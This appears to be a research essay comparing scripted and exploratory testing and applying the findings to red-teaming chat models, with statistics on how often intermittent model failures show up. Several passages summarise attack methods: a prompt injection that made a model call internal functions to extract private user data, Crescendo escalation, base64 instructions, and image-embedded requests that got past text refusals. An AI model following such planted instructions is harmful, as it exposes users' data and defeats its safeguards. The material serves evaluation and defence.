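Shah and colleagues' interviewees agreed that scripted testing is only as good as the test cases, and two added that the test cases depend on the designer's skill and knowledge of the field. Scripted testing therefore needs skill mainly from the people who write the scripts, which suits a company with two experts and twenty novices, whereas exploratory testing demands it from every tester. *How is Exploratory Testing Used?*, by Pfahl, Yin and colleagues, reports a survey in which 14 of 44 people who used exploratory testing named its high demands on the tester as a disadvantage, more than named any other.

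There is less evidence that novices do well with an expert's scripts. One focus group participant thought scripts were the easiest way to start learning, and that a beginner left to explore would be "completely lost". Another said that people who just follow the steps may miss the criteria for passing the test. Participants said that newcomers often find new defects because they see the product differently, but a newcomer who only follows steps has little chance to find them. In the Polish experiment, professionals did better with ready-made test cases, which supports the case for scripts. The two-day test of the web publishing system shows that novices can manage without them. None of the experiments described here compared novices running an expert's scripts with novices exploring the same program.

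Three of the five interviewees said that companies need scripts when the law or a regulator requires documented proof of testing. The five included Michael Bolton, the owner of DevelopSense, and James Bach, the founder of Satisfice, but the paper doesn't show whether either was among the three.

Auditors need a record of testing, and a script is only one kind. DevelopSense's *An Exploratory Tester's Notebook* argues that notes, diagrams and session sheets can also demonstrate diligent testing. The auditors of the medical equipment maker Maquet accepted session-based records, though alongside tests based on requirements. Testers at Ericsson told Ghazi and colleagues that free exploration is a poor way to check legal requirements, because few testers know the law. One said that a tester needs a checklist "unless you are a lawyer", though a checklist isn't a script by Kaner's definition.

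### When reuse pays for the writing

The most common defence of scripts is that a company writes them once and uses them many times. The hours from the replication of the jEdit experiment allow a rough test of this. Students took 14.12 hours on average to write their scripts and 5.35 hours to run them, while exploring took 4.58 hours. The table gives the total hours if every later round took as long as the first:

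| Rounds of testing | Exploring | Scripts run by people | Scripts run by a machine at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.58 | 19.47 | 14.12 |
| 3 | 13.74 | 30.17 | 14.12 |
| 4 | 18.32 | 35.52 | 14.12 |
| 10 | 45.80 | 67.62 | 14.12 |

If people run the scripts, reusing them never makes up for the time spent writing them, because each run takes longer than a round of exploring, and the total difference grows with every round. If a machine runs them without using any of the testers' time, scripts take less total time than exploring from the fourth round on.

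Both results are less certain than they look. The finding that scripts never save time overall depends on a difference of about 46 minutes per round, in hours that the students reported themselves. People usually get faster at a task they repeat. If running the scripts took only three hours from the second round on, and exploring still took 4.58 hours, scripts would take less total time from the eleventh round, though explorers would probably get faster too.

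Running scripts by machine still takes human work, because somebody has to turn the written steps into a program, update it when the product changes and find out why a test failed. Itkonen lists the cost and upkeep of automated tests among their most serious practical problems. Suppose that programming the tests takes as long as writing them did, and that upkeep takes an hour per round. Scripts then start to save time overall in the eighth round instead of the fourth. If upkeep takes more than 4.58 hours per round, they never save time.

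Other assumptions put scripts at an unfair disadvantage. A company would probably polish its test cases less than the students did. If it wrote them in half the time, it would make up the writing time in the second round, assuming the machine's runs take no tester time. Recording exploratory sessions could reduce the writing time further.

The calculation also ignores a difference between a round of exploring and a run of the scripts. After ten rounds, explorers may have examined the program in ten different ways, but perhaps nobody has checked since the third round that "cats" still comes back as "cats". The scripts check that on every run, though they check little else. Comparing hours shows which approach takes less time, but a manager also has to decide how much it is worth to know that functions that worked yesterday still work.

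### The pesticide paradox

A test that has already passed several times rarely reveals anything new. Boris Beizer, who wrote textbooks on testing, called this the pesticide paradox in 1990, because the insects that survive a pesticide are resistant to it. Itkonen's review of the literature includes a recommendation to use exploratory testing when scripts have become "tired" and no longer reveal many defects. He also notes that, according to many authors, people find most new defects by manual testing, even at companies with automated tests.

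The name is slightly misleading, since faults don't evolve resistance. Programmers repair the faults that the tests expose, and the others stay. In the invented editor, the four scripts reveal the missing warning on the first run. Once the programmer has added the warning, all four will pass every time, while the length fault remains. (A fixed set of prompts for an AI model can lose its value in another way, if the prompts find their way into the model's training.)

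Scripts are still useful for regression testing, which checks whether a change has broken something. Suppose the programmer reworks the save function and accidentally makes the editor drop the last letter of every file. The script that expects "cats" fails for the first time in a year. Because it passed the day before, she knows which change to examine and can fix the bug before it affects customers.

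A manager who counts defects per run will undervalue scripted tests. If a set of tests runs on 250 nights and reveals a problem on five, 98 per cent of the runs find nothing. But the programmers learn of each problem within a day, and on the other nights they learn that they can keep building on what they have. Whether this is worth the upkeep depends on how often the program changes and how much harm a broken function would do. It may not be worth it for a part of the program that nobody changes any more.

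The paradox affects exploratory testers as well. A tester who knows a product well tends to test it the same way each time. One focus group participant said that the team found new defects every time someone new joined. A company whose scripts find few new defects should therefore try new testers as well as new tests.

### How companies mix the two

All five practitioners whom Shah and colleagues interviewed wanted to use exploratory testing alongside scripts. The researchers designed a hybrid process with help from four practitioners. The team starts with a plan, then writes test cases from the requirements. It also writes missions, which resemble the charters of session-based testing. Testers explore the program freely to get to know it, run the test cases, and then carry out the missions in sessions of 30 to 90 minutes. A test leader debriefs each tester, and the discussion may lead to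 new missions. The team can change the order or return to an earlier step.

Shah and colleagues derived this process by listing the weaknesses of each approach beside the strengths of the other. Some entries conflict. The tables list easier isolation of defects as a strength of exploring and slow isolation of their causes as a weakness, and they list regression testing as a strength of both approaches. Many entries come from expert opinion. More importantly, pairing a weakness with a strength doesn't show that a combination will keep only the strengths. A team could do the work of scripting and still be unable to say what its explorers covered. The researchers left trials on real projects to later work.

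Ghazi and colleagues tried to calculate the right mixture at Ericsson, where testing was mostly scripted. Seven testers, with 15 to 24 years' experience at the company, divided 100 points among 17 criteria. They gave 20 points each to checking requirements, reproducing defects and finding unknown defects, and 10 each to four others, including tracing coverage. They also agreed on a mark from 1 to 3 for how well each of the five levels of exploration served each criterion. The method multiplies the marks by the points and adds them up, and each level's share of the total score becomes its recommended share of testing time:

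| Level | Recommended share of time |
|---|---|
| Freestyle | 16% |
| High exploration | 18% |
| Medium exploration | 23% |
| Low exploration | 22% |
| Fully scripted | 21% |

The two freest levels together get 34 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent at the time, so Ghazi and colleagues advised the company to explore more. The published marks produce these figures, although one mark is a 4 on a scale that ends at 3. Correcting it still gives 34 per cent. The paper's conclusion recommends "at least" 40 per cent, which doesn't match the calculation.

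The arithmetic is a bigger problem, because it pulls every answer towards an even split. A level with the worst possible mark on everything would still get at least 8 per cent of the testing time, and one with perfect marks could never get more than 43. An even split would give the two freest levels 40 per cent, so at 34 they scored below average. If the testers had expressed the same opinions with marks from 0 to 2, those two levels would have got 30 per cent. The figures therefore only weakly support any particular division of time. Ghazi and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to start a discussion, and it did that. For example, the testers discovered that they disagreed about what a critical defect was.

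Pfahl and colleagues surveyed testers in Estonia and Finland about their work in the summer of 2013 and received 50 responses, 44 of them from users of exploratory testing. Of these users, 34 also did automated testing, and half of those at least sometimes did exploratory testing in connection with it. Almost half of the 44 worked on safety-critical software, so exploratory testing isn't confined to products where failures are harmless, though the survey doesn't show how much of that software's testing was exploratory. It also can't show how common exploratory testing is, because people who like it were more likely to answer. Even among these users, six called exploratory testing hard to record, and six of the group's 15 suggestions for improving their own practice concerned records or reports.

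Focus group participants described a way to combine the approaches over time. Testers explore early, when the product is new to everyone, then turn the useful tests into scripts they can repeat as the release approaches.

At the Swedish aircraft maker Saab, exploratory testing came after automated tests. *Exploratory Testing of Large-Scale Systems* (Mårtensson, Ståhl and Bosch, 2017) describes ten months of testing on a new version of the Gripen fighter. Each new software build first had to pass the earlier tests. Teams of experienced engineers from different subsystems then explored it in a ground rig, with a test pilot at the controls of a replica cockpit. They planned scenarios such as a chain of events set off by a hardware problem. After each session they discussed whether an earlier test should have caught what they had found, which could reveal gaps in those tests.

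These teams filed more problem reports than the company's other test teams, and most of the 25 participants interviewed liked the method. But the company had picked the engineers for their experience, so we can't tell whether the method or their experience led to the extra reports. The count also doesn't show how many reports were important or new. Mårtensson also worked for Saab. Still, the case shows that a company can use exploratory testing on a very complex, dangerous product without giving up its automated tests.

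Later researchers looked for the factors that make exploratory testing succeed in large projects. Mårtensson, Martini and colleagues, in *Excellence in Exploratory Testing*, reviewed 129 publications and found none that summarised these factors, so they compiled their own list. Mårtensson, Stahl and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and effective exploratory testing of large-scale software systems*, worked with representatives of six multinational companies to develop the list into a model. One of the model's four themes is recording and reporting, which practitioners had named as a weakness in 2005.

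### The dispute over ISO 29119

The first parts of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an international standard for software testing, came out in 2013 and led to a public quarrel over how much testers should write down. Shah and colleagues, who used a draft, say the standard aims to be a single definitive one for the vocabulary, processes, documents and techniques of testing. In August 2014 the consultant James Christie attacked it in a conference talk, and the International Society for Software Testing started a petition to have it withdrawn.

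The critics, many of them from the context-driven school, argued that no single process suits every project and that the standard would make testers produce documents when they should be testing. They also denied that it represented a consensus among testers, and suspected that consultants and training firms would profit from it. When told that nobody has to follow a standard, they answered that a standard becomes compulsory in practice once customers write it into contracts.

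Stuart Reid, who led the group that wrote the standard, replied that companies could adapt it to their needs and that it recognises exploratory testing as a valid approach. Volunteers from many countries had written it under ISO's usual consensus rules. Supporters also thought common terms and processes would help customers who buy testing from another company and can't easily judge its quality.

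The hybrid process supports Reid on one point, since Shah and colleagues fitted free exploration into the draft standard without much difficulty. But the critics have a good point that a small firm can't treat the standard as voluntary if a customer it needs demands it in a contract, and may not get to decide which parts to leave out. Neither side offered measurements of how following the standard affects the number of defects a team finds or the hours it spends on paperwork.

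## Which findings should hold for generative models, and on what assumptions

The findings so far come from ordinary programs, so applying them to a generative model means arguing from analogy. The argument assumes that something about the testing work caused the finding in software, that the same cause is present when people probe a model, and that nothing about models cancels its effect. If all three assumptions are true, the finding should hold for models too.

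The last premise, that a failure can be reproduced on demand, is easy to overlook. The invented text editor loses "bats" every time, but a chat model may fail on a prompt once and then answer it well nine times. Advice that depends on this premise therefore doesn't carry over to chat models.

The first premise is often uncertain too, because researchers counted defects more carefully than they studied why testers found them. Several of the causes below are therefore guesses. But people who probe models have little else to rely on. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for red teaming by the public, describes AI red teaming as lacking "a coherent theoretical foundation".

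### The cost of writing tests first

Students in the jEdit experiments spent many hours writing test cases, but found about as many defects when they explored without them. The writing probably took so long because they had to spell out steps and expected results in full. A prompt is quicker to write than those steps, since it is often only a sentence or two, but the expected result takes longer. For the text editor it was a single word, while for a question from a grieving user an evaluator may need a page of criteria, and some answers will still fall outside them. An evaluator who writes prompts and criteria by hand and uses them once should therefore gain about as little from the effort as the students did.

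Software can now do much of the writing that scripted tests require. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's red team had so many products to test that working entirely by hand became impractical. The team built PyRIT, an open-source tool that uses models to vary a prompt, carry out attacks and score the answers. A tool like this almost eliminates the hours of writing that counted against scripts in the experiments.

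People still have to judge the answers wherever a program can't. If a tool sends 1,000 prompts and a person spends two minutes on each answer, reading them takes about 33 hours. Prompts that are easy to generate may also add little if they only vary ideas the designer already had. Maaret Pyhäjärvi, a testing specialist at the consulting firm CGI, makes a related objection on her blog, Visible Quality (2026). When people ask her about generating test cases with AI, she tells them that test cases were never what anyone wanted.

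Her figures suggest that cheap automation doesn't replace exploring. In Pyhäjärvi (2026), in *Exploratory testing reimagined*, she compares how many problems different testers found in a small to-do list application:

| Who tested | Problems found |
|---|---|
| Exploratory tester with AI | 73 |
| Exploratory tester | 45 |
| AI with a human | 40 |
| Traditional testers (57 people) | 13.5 |
| AI without a human | 4 |

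The top score has to be 100 per cent because the 73 problems it counts are also the benchmark's full list. The slides don't show how many people produced the other high scores or how much time anyone had. The table is only indirect evidence about probing models, because AI has improved since May 2026 and the application tested was an ordinary program.

The finding should hold when people write prompts and criteria by hand, but not when software writes and runs the prompts and can reliably judge the answers.

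### Failures that take several turns

Quick feedback ought to help testers find failures that need several conditions at once, though the jEdit experiments gave only weak evidence that it does. There is better reason to expect it to help in a conversation, because a tester who scripts one has to write the third message before seeing the second reply. If she plans to ask for a medicine's usual dose and then object to the figure, her objection makes no sense when the model declines to give one. A tester who is exploring can ask why it declined and continue from there.

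Microsoft's team used this kind of freedom. In one operation described by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the testers used prompts in less common languages to discover the names of a system's internal functions. They then hid instructions in material the model would read, which made it write a script calling those functions, and they ran the script to extract private user data. They could not have written those instructions without first finding the names. The team also held long conversations with chatbots while playing a user who had lost a loved one or was thinking of self-harm, because the danger in such conversations may lie in how they develop.

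A program can adapt too. PyRIT includes an automated version of Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless requests and escalates over several turns. The advantage therefore comes from using the last answer to choose the next message, whether a person or a program does it. Quick feedback should matter more for chat models than it did for jEdit. The main danger is that an evaluator may change direction because of a fluke reply.

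### Different people and domain experts

Testers found different defects because they brought different knowledge and habits to the same program. A chat model takes questions on almost any subject and in many languages, so those differences can affect more of the testing. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red teaming methods, cites research showing that race, gender and region influence what people judge objectionable. Yet most red teamers in the earlier projects it reviews were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and most red teaming was in English. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends public red teaming as a complement to expert work because it widens the range of risks tested.

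A varied group of testers can still duplicate each other's work. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red teaming exercises and found that some evaluators with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, while experts with more time explored other risks in more detail. Charters that assign each person a different area might prevent some of this duplication.

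Testing in an extra language may also add less than expected. Microsoft tested the Phi-3.5 family of small models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models' safety training was only in English, but their refusals carried over to the other three languages surprisingly well. Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open whether this holds for languages with less training text.

The finding should hold, but it will be harder to measure. When two people report different defects in a text editor, they probably tried or noticed different things. Two evaluators can send a model identical prompts and still report different failures by chance, so little overlap in a team's reports doesn't necessarily mean the team is diverse.

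The case for using domain experts is even stronger. Testers of ordinary software can recognise many failures, such as crashes and garbled layouts, through general knowledge. But Bolton and Bach (2025) argue in *What Are We Thinking in the Age of AI?* that language models produce answers that look good whether or not they are right, so real experts must judge anything that could pass for expertise. If so, general knowledge will reveal a smaller share of failures in a model than in ordinary software, and testers will need domain knowledge to find more of them.

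Microsoft's experience fits this. Its team found that a model could judge whether an answer contained hate speech or explicit sexual content, but was less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, so the team brought in specialists for those subjects. Models have become better judges since January 2025, so fewer answers may now need an expert, but someone still has to determine which ones do.

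System knowledge, which helped most often in Itkonen and colleagues' field study, may be less useful for testing generative models. Red teamers know, for example, that large models can often follow instructions written in base64, a text encoding that smaller models may not understand, so they don't waste time trying it on a small one. But this knowledge goes out of date when the next model arrives, whereas a tester of engineering software can use what she knows about the product for years.

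### False reports

The finding that scripted testers file more false reports is the least likely to carry over. Itkonen and Mäntylä's explanation relies on explorers working out what several failures have in common. Explorers can do this with a text editor, where a few more edits reveal the rule, but often can't with a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that even a team that has found a prompt that produces a harmful answer has little insight into why it does, or into which other prompts would do the same. Explorers, like scripted testers, may therefore mistake two reports of the same weakness for two weaknesses.

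The definition is also a problem because it counts a report as false if nobody can reproduce the defect. A model that gives dangerous advice once in 20 conversations has a real problem, but a colleague who tries the prompt three times will probably see nothing wrong. The definition would therefore favor a scripted evaluator who sends every prompt 50 times over explorers who report whatever they saw once.

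In scripted testing of models, false reports can also come from the judge, the program that scores thousands of answers. It can mistake a quotation for an endorsement, or a polite refusal for help. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call such judges "often highly imperfect". Which approach produces more false reports will depend on the judge and the number of repeats, and neither can be predicted from the jEdit experiments.

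### A session record for a chat model

Session-based testing doesn't depend on what the tester is testing. Red teaming also has the reporting problem that sessions address. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting, and the organisations behind only three of the six exercises had published examples of the harmful behaviour they found. One of those three released all 38,961 of its attacks.

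A software session sheet would still leave out much of what another person needs to check the work. The invented record below, from a session with a chat assistant that answers employees' pay questions, adds the rows from "Model version" to "Repeats".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Charter | Find out whether the assistant keeps to the correct tax rate when an employee disputes it. |
| Tester and time | A payroll clerk, 12 May, 14:00 to 15:30 |
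| Use of time | Testing 60%, investigating failures 30%, setup 10%. On charter 90%, opportunity 10%. |
| Model version | The supplier's full dated name for the model, not just "the payroll assistant" |
| System prompt | Version 7, saved in full with this record |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, replies limited to 500 tokens |
| Rest of the system | Content filter on. The assistant can search this year's tax tables. |
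| Transcripts | All 14 conversations in full, including those without a failure, and all 40 repeats |
| Repeats | Same three messages in 20 new conversations: 6 failures. Same messages without the old payslip: 0 failures in 20. |
| Notes | Polite doubt had no effect. Claiming to be an accountant had none either. |
| Failures | When the employee mentions a payslip from last year, the assistant sometimes switches to last year's rate. |
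| Issues | Should the assistant state a rate at all, or refer people to the payroll office? |

The system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message, and changing one sentence in it can change the answers. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of words. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, but the rates for individual prompts changed a great deal, so someone who repeats one prompt at another temperature may get a very different result. Results can also change over time, because suppliers sometimes update a model without announcing it.

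With a model, the exact words are part of the test, so a summary such as "disputed the tax rate" isn't enough. A full transcript is easy to keep. Conversations in which the clerk found no failure are worth keeping too, because a payroll expert may later spot a wrong answer in them.

Repeating a conversation is less exact than repeating a prompt. The clerk wrote her third message in response to a particular second reply, and that reply will differ in a new conversation. Her message may no longer fit, so the record also includes the transcripts of the repeats.

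Feffer and colleagues list questions for red teams. Some overlap with this record, such as those about the model's version, the time limit and whether anyone could reproduce the exercise. Others concern the whole project, such as who is on the team, what blind spots its members may share and who will fix the problems they find. A team could cover both kinds by filling in a session sheet for each block of work and answering the project questions once.

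Debriefings may also help managers notice when a red teamer needs a break. Red teamers may spend their days reading violent or disturbing text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that they need mental health support and ways to stop. The last item on the Bach brothers' debriefing agenda is how the tester feels, so a manager who follows it already asks about this after every session.

Sessions should therefore make it possible to report on how models were probed too, if the record includes these additional fields, though the evidence from software testing was never strong.

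### How builders of model-based software test it

Developers who put a model inside an application already have to choose between scripted and exploratory testing. *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 99 individual reports by students on a third-year university course. The students had worked in 21 teams of four to six to build applications around a language model, such as meal planners, quiz makers and digital wardrobes.

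Magalhaes and colleagues found that manual exploratory testing was the most common approach, followed by ad hoc testing. Fewer teams used scripted tests. Some also wrote automated tests for individual pieces of code, and fewer wrote automated tests of how the pieces worked together. Most teams combined several approaches. The study gives no percentages, so we don't know how much more common exploratory testing was.

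They call testing exploratory if the students had a charter or goals, and ad hoc if they improvised without records or repeatable steps. Their own quotations show that the two are hard to tell apart. One student whose testing they classed as exploratory wrote that the team "mainly tried different prompts and analyzed the results". Another, classed as ad hoc, entered prompts and judged by hand whether the answers were relevant and accurate. If some reports could fit either category, the order of the top two categories means little, but the finding that scripts came third is safer.

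Even the scripted testing relied partly on human judgment. One student described writing test cases to set the inputs in advance, then reading the outputs to see whether they followed the prompt. Other teams had a program check the format of an answer and people check its content. This division makes sense because a program can easily check whether a recipe has a title and a list of ingredients, but not whether it would taste good.

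Many of the errors came from the applications rather than the model. Applications crashed on answers they couldn't process, or passed the wrong data between their parts. Ordinary scripted tests are good at catching such errors, including when they reappear after a later change.

The participants were students on one course, whose teachers had taught them both exploratory and scripted testing and graded their testing. ChatGPT picked out and labelled the passages, though two researchers checked every one. The study shows how beginners cope when they have no expected answer to compare with. Nobody counted failures, so it doesn't show that exploring found more of them than scripts would have.

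### What testers, red teamers and critics conclude

Michael Bolton and James Bach think most of a tester's work stays the same when the product contains AI. Testers still have to learn about the product, identify risks, design experiments and find ways to recognise problems. But they say scripted test cases "will not fly" for the part that uses a language model, because its output varies. They advise testers to use the product and watch closely.

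Their own experiments look rather like scripted testing. Bach made 4,080 attempts to get ChatGPT to produce simple test data in a standard format, and 57 per cent failed. The two also asked two models to review a specification and then asked "Are you sure this is right?", repeating the exchange 25 times at each of three temperatures. *Seriously Testing LLMs* (James Bach, 2025) describes a test in which a program asks a model many times to list every item of one kind in a text, such as people's names, and then asks repeatedly whether each listed item is there. A consistent model would give identical lists and confirm every item each time. The test needs no outside oracle, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would pass it.

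Each run was scripted by the definitions used for ordinary software, because a person fixed the prompts in advance and a program sent them. Bolton and Bach explored between runs. In the specification experiment, they were looking for cases where a model changed its answer, but noticed that the first answers differed widely from one another, so they wrote new code to compare the headings in those answers. In practice, they reject a script that a tester runs once with one exact expected answer, but fixed prompts that a program repeats many times are an important part of their method.

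Repeating tests can take a lot of computing time. One version of Bach's consistency test, with one model, one text and one prompt, took 1,420 calls to the model. He wanted to run 500 variations, or about 710,000 calls, which he estimated would take his desktop computer about a year. *Serious Data From Testing LLMs* (Bach, 2025) reports a later trial in which four models had to retrieve the ingredients of an apple pie from a text with four recipes. GPT-4.1 was much more reliable than the others. When a reader doubted that this result applied to other tasks, Bach agreed that such results are hard to generalise from, but replied that a developer building that kind of tool would want to know. He and Bolton sell a class on testing AI. Newer models have overtaken the ones they tested, but their case for repeating tests doesn't depend on those figures.

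Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with set scoring. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but they measure kinds of harm that somebody already had in mind. Red teamers can discover new kinds, which can then be added to a benchmark. The Swedish focus groups described a similar process for ordinary software, in which testers explore early and turn the useful tests into scripts. In one operation, Bullwinkel's team tried various techniques on a model that reads images and found that it usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the same instructions appeared in a picture. After a discovery like this, testers can check every later version with a fixed set of pictures.

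The team also mixes the approaches within single projects. To look for gender bias in an image generator, testers wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender, ran each prompt 50 times, and labelled the images by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many weaknesses people found by hand and how many PyRIT found, so their lessons are opinions based on experience, much like the early reports on session-based testing.

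Critics object less to open-ended probing than to the claims companies base on it. Feffer and colleagues found that the six exercises differed in their purpose, their teams, the access those teams had and what happened to the results. They accept that red teaming may help companies make their models safer, but think offering it as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". Bullwinkel and colleagues would probably agree, since one of their eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, still describes methods for measuring the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI as "nascent".

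Chouldechova and colleagues criticise the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. If one attack succeeds 65 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, the first isn't necessarily better, because the two rates may measure different things. Nobody would compare three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. Studies differ in their prompts, in their settings and in whether they count one attempt or the best of many. The judge also has to measure something that matters. A rule that an answer is harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus" would be precise but wouldn't measure harm.

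This criticism applies to fixed prompts as well as to exploring, but an evaluator using fixed prompts can address it by sending two models the same prompts under the same conditions and checking a sample of the judge's decisions by hand. Explorers choose different prompts for each model, so their failure counts can't show which model fails less often. One transcript can show that a model is capable of giving a harmful answer, but fifty sessions without a harmful answer may only mean that nobody tried the right prompt.

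## Failures that appear only some of the time

Sometimes a tester tries a prompt that can trigger a failure and still gets a good answer. In the invented payroll session, the same three messages led the assistant to the wrong tax rate in 6 of 20 new conversations. If the true failure rate is 30 per cent, a clerk who tried them once had a 70 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

A failure rate is the probability that a model fails on a given prompt under given settings. The text editor with the length fault had a failure rate of 100 per cent when changing "cats" to "bats" and zero when changing it to "kittens", so one run of each change was enough to show whether it failed. A model's rate can be anywhere in between, so one run gives little information about it.

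### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the decoder usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model then calculates the next probabilities from the text so far, including the new token. Suppose the payroll assistant has written "Your tax rate is", and this year's rate has a probability of 98 per cent and last year's 2 per cent. About one employee in 50 will see last year's rate, and the rest of the answer may justify it.

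A different token can also lead to a different action. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer support system that checks an account in one run and passes the same complaint to a human in another. An operator can make the random draws repeat by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates them. Even then, the answer repeats only if the model, the full text it receives and the arithmetic are also identical. A web page or database that the system reads can still change between runs.

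A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the decoder always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which researchers sent a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

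A model can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits adds 100 and 0.4 and gets 100, then adds another 0.4 and still gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. A busy server processes more requests together than a quiet one, which can change the order of the additions. Other people's requests can therefore affect which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change the answers.

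When the researchers at Thinking Machines Lab forced the additions into a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, their better version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that in one case, a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the whole server's output by 56 per cent, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why operators mostly keep these methods for debugging. Anyone testing a commercial chatbot from outside can expect some variation at any temperature.

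### How many runs it takes

If a prompt fails with probability p on each run, n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Failure rate | Chance of a failure in 10 runs | Chance in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

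If a prompt causes a failure 2 per cent of the time, a colleague who tries it ten times to check the report has an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Under the jEdit researchers' rule, the report would then count as false.

The same formula can be used to bound the failure rate when no run has failed. If the true rate were 1 per cent, 300 runs without a failure would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. So after 300 clean runs, an evaluator can put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the rate. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same bound. After ten clean runs the upper bound is still 26 per cent (the approximation gives 30), which is not very reassuring if the failure is dangerous medical advice.

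When a failure appears only some of the time, testers need a new definition of "finding" it. A single transcript may be enough to act on if the answer is very harmful. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that an input that produces a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs. A useful report therefore also states how many runs were made and how many failed.

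### One failure in one run

An exploratory tester usually sees a failure once, on a prompt she has sent once. With one failure in one run, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is 2.5 to 100 per cent. The failure might affect every user who sends that prompt, or only one in 40.

Counting the first run also biases her estimate of the failure rate, since she is repeating this prompt only because it failed. Suppose she sends 100 different prompts once each, and each fails 2 per cent of the time. On average, two of them fail. She picks one of those, repeats it ten times and counts all 11 runs. The first run is always a failure and the other ten add 0.2 failures on average, so her estimate averages 1.2 in 11, or 11 per cent, more than five times the true rate. If she counts only the ten repeats, the bias disappears.

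The payroll clerk saw the failure in 6 of 20 new conversations that included the old payslip, which gives an interval of 12 to 54 per cent for the failure rate. The interval is wide, but it excludes a very rare failure. She saw no failures in 20 conversations without the payslip. If the payslip made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so she has good evidence that it matters.

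When the clerk is testing a conversation, she also has to decide how much of it to repeat. Suppose the assistant's second reply is hesitant in 30 per cent of conversations, and the assistant gives the wrong rate in 20 per cent of those and never in the others. The clerk will see the error in 20 per cent of her repeats if she resends the saved conversation, including the hesitant reply, and in 6 per cent if she starts again with only her own messages. The first figure helps a developer who is studying the failure, and the second is closer to what employees would experience.

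A good answer can also mislead an explorer. If a prompt fails 20 per cent of the time, she will probably get a good answer on the first try and move on. This weakens the main advantage of exploring, which is that each result guides the next test. Sending a promising prompt five times before moving on would raise her chance of seeing the failure from 20 to 67 per cent.

### 300 prompts once or 30 prompts ten times

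A script that sends each prompt once has the same weakness, since it misses a failure with a rate of 2 per cent 49 times out of 50. But repeats use up runs that could have gone to new prompts. Suppose an evaluator can afford 300 runs, and the prompts she might write have an average failure rate of 2 per cent. She expects six failures whichever way she divides the runs. The number of different prompts that reveal a failure depends on how the failures are spread:

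| How the failures are spread | 300 prompts, one run each | 30 prompts, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 2% of the time | 6 | 5.5 |
| One prompt in ten fails 20% of the time, the rest never | 6 | 2.7 |
| One prompt in 50 always fails, the rest never | 6 | 0.6 |

Running more prompts once each is at least as good in every row, and ten times better in the last. An evaluator who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible, or to estimate the average rate, should therefore prefer 300 prompts if she can write that many.

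With single runs, she can't tell the three rows apart. Six prompts fail in each case, and she doesn't know whether they fail every time or one time in 50. She also can't trust the prompts that passed. In the second row, 24 of the 30 prompts that are prone to failure pass. A sensible compromise is to run all 300 prompts once and then do 50 fresh runs of each prompt that failed. If one particular prompt has to be safe, such as a message from someone thinking of suicide, she needs hundreds of runs of that prompt and of others like it.

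Single runs also make poor regression tests. Magalhaes and colleagues mention earlier research that found regression testing unreliable because identical prompts can produce different outputs. If a script has 100 prompts and each fails 1 per cent of the time, at least one will fail in 63 per cent of runs, even if nobody has changed anything. A developer who investigates every new failure will waste a lot of time. Comparing the total number of failures before and after a change makes more sense, with enough runs to tell a real increase from luck.

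### Whether a repair worked

Suppose a prompt fails in 5 of 20 runs. The developers rewrite the system prompt, and the original prompt then fails in 2 of 20. The observed failure rate has fallen from 25 to 10 per cent, but this is weak evidence that the rewrite helped. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.41. If the rewrite had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 41 per cent of the time. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall from 25 to 10 per cent, the developers would need a little over 100 runs before the change and the same number after it.

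If the second set of runs had contained no failures, the p-value would have been just under 0.05. That would be fair evidence that the change helped, but 20 clean runs still leave an upper bound of 14 per cent on the failure rate.

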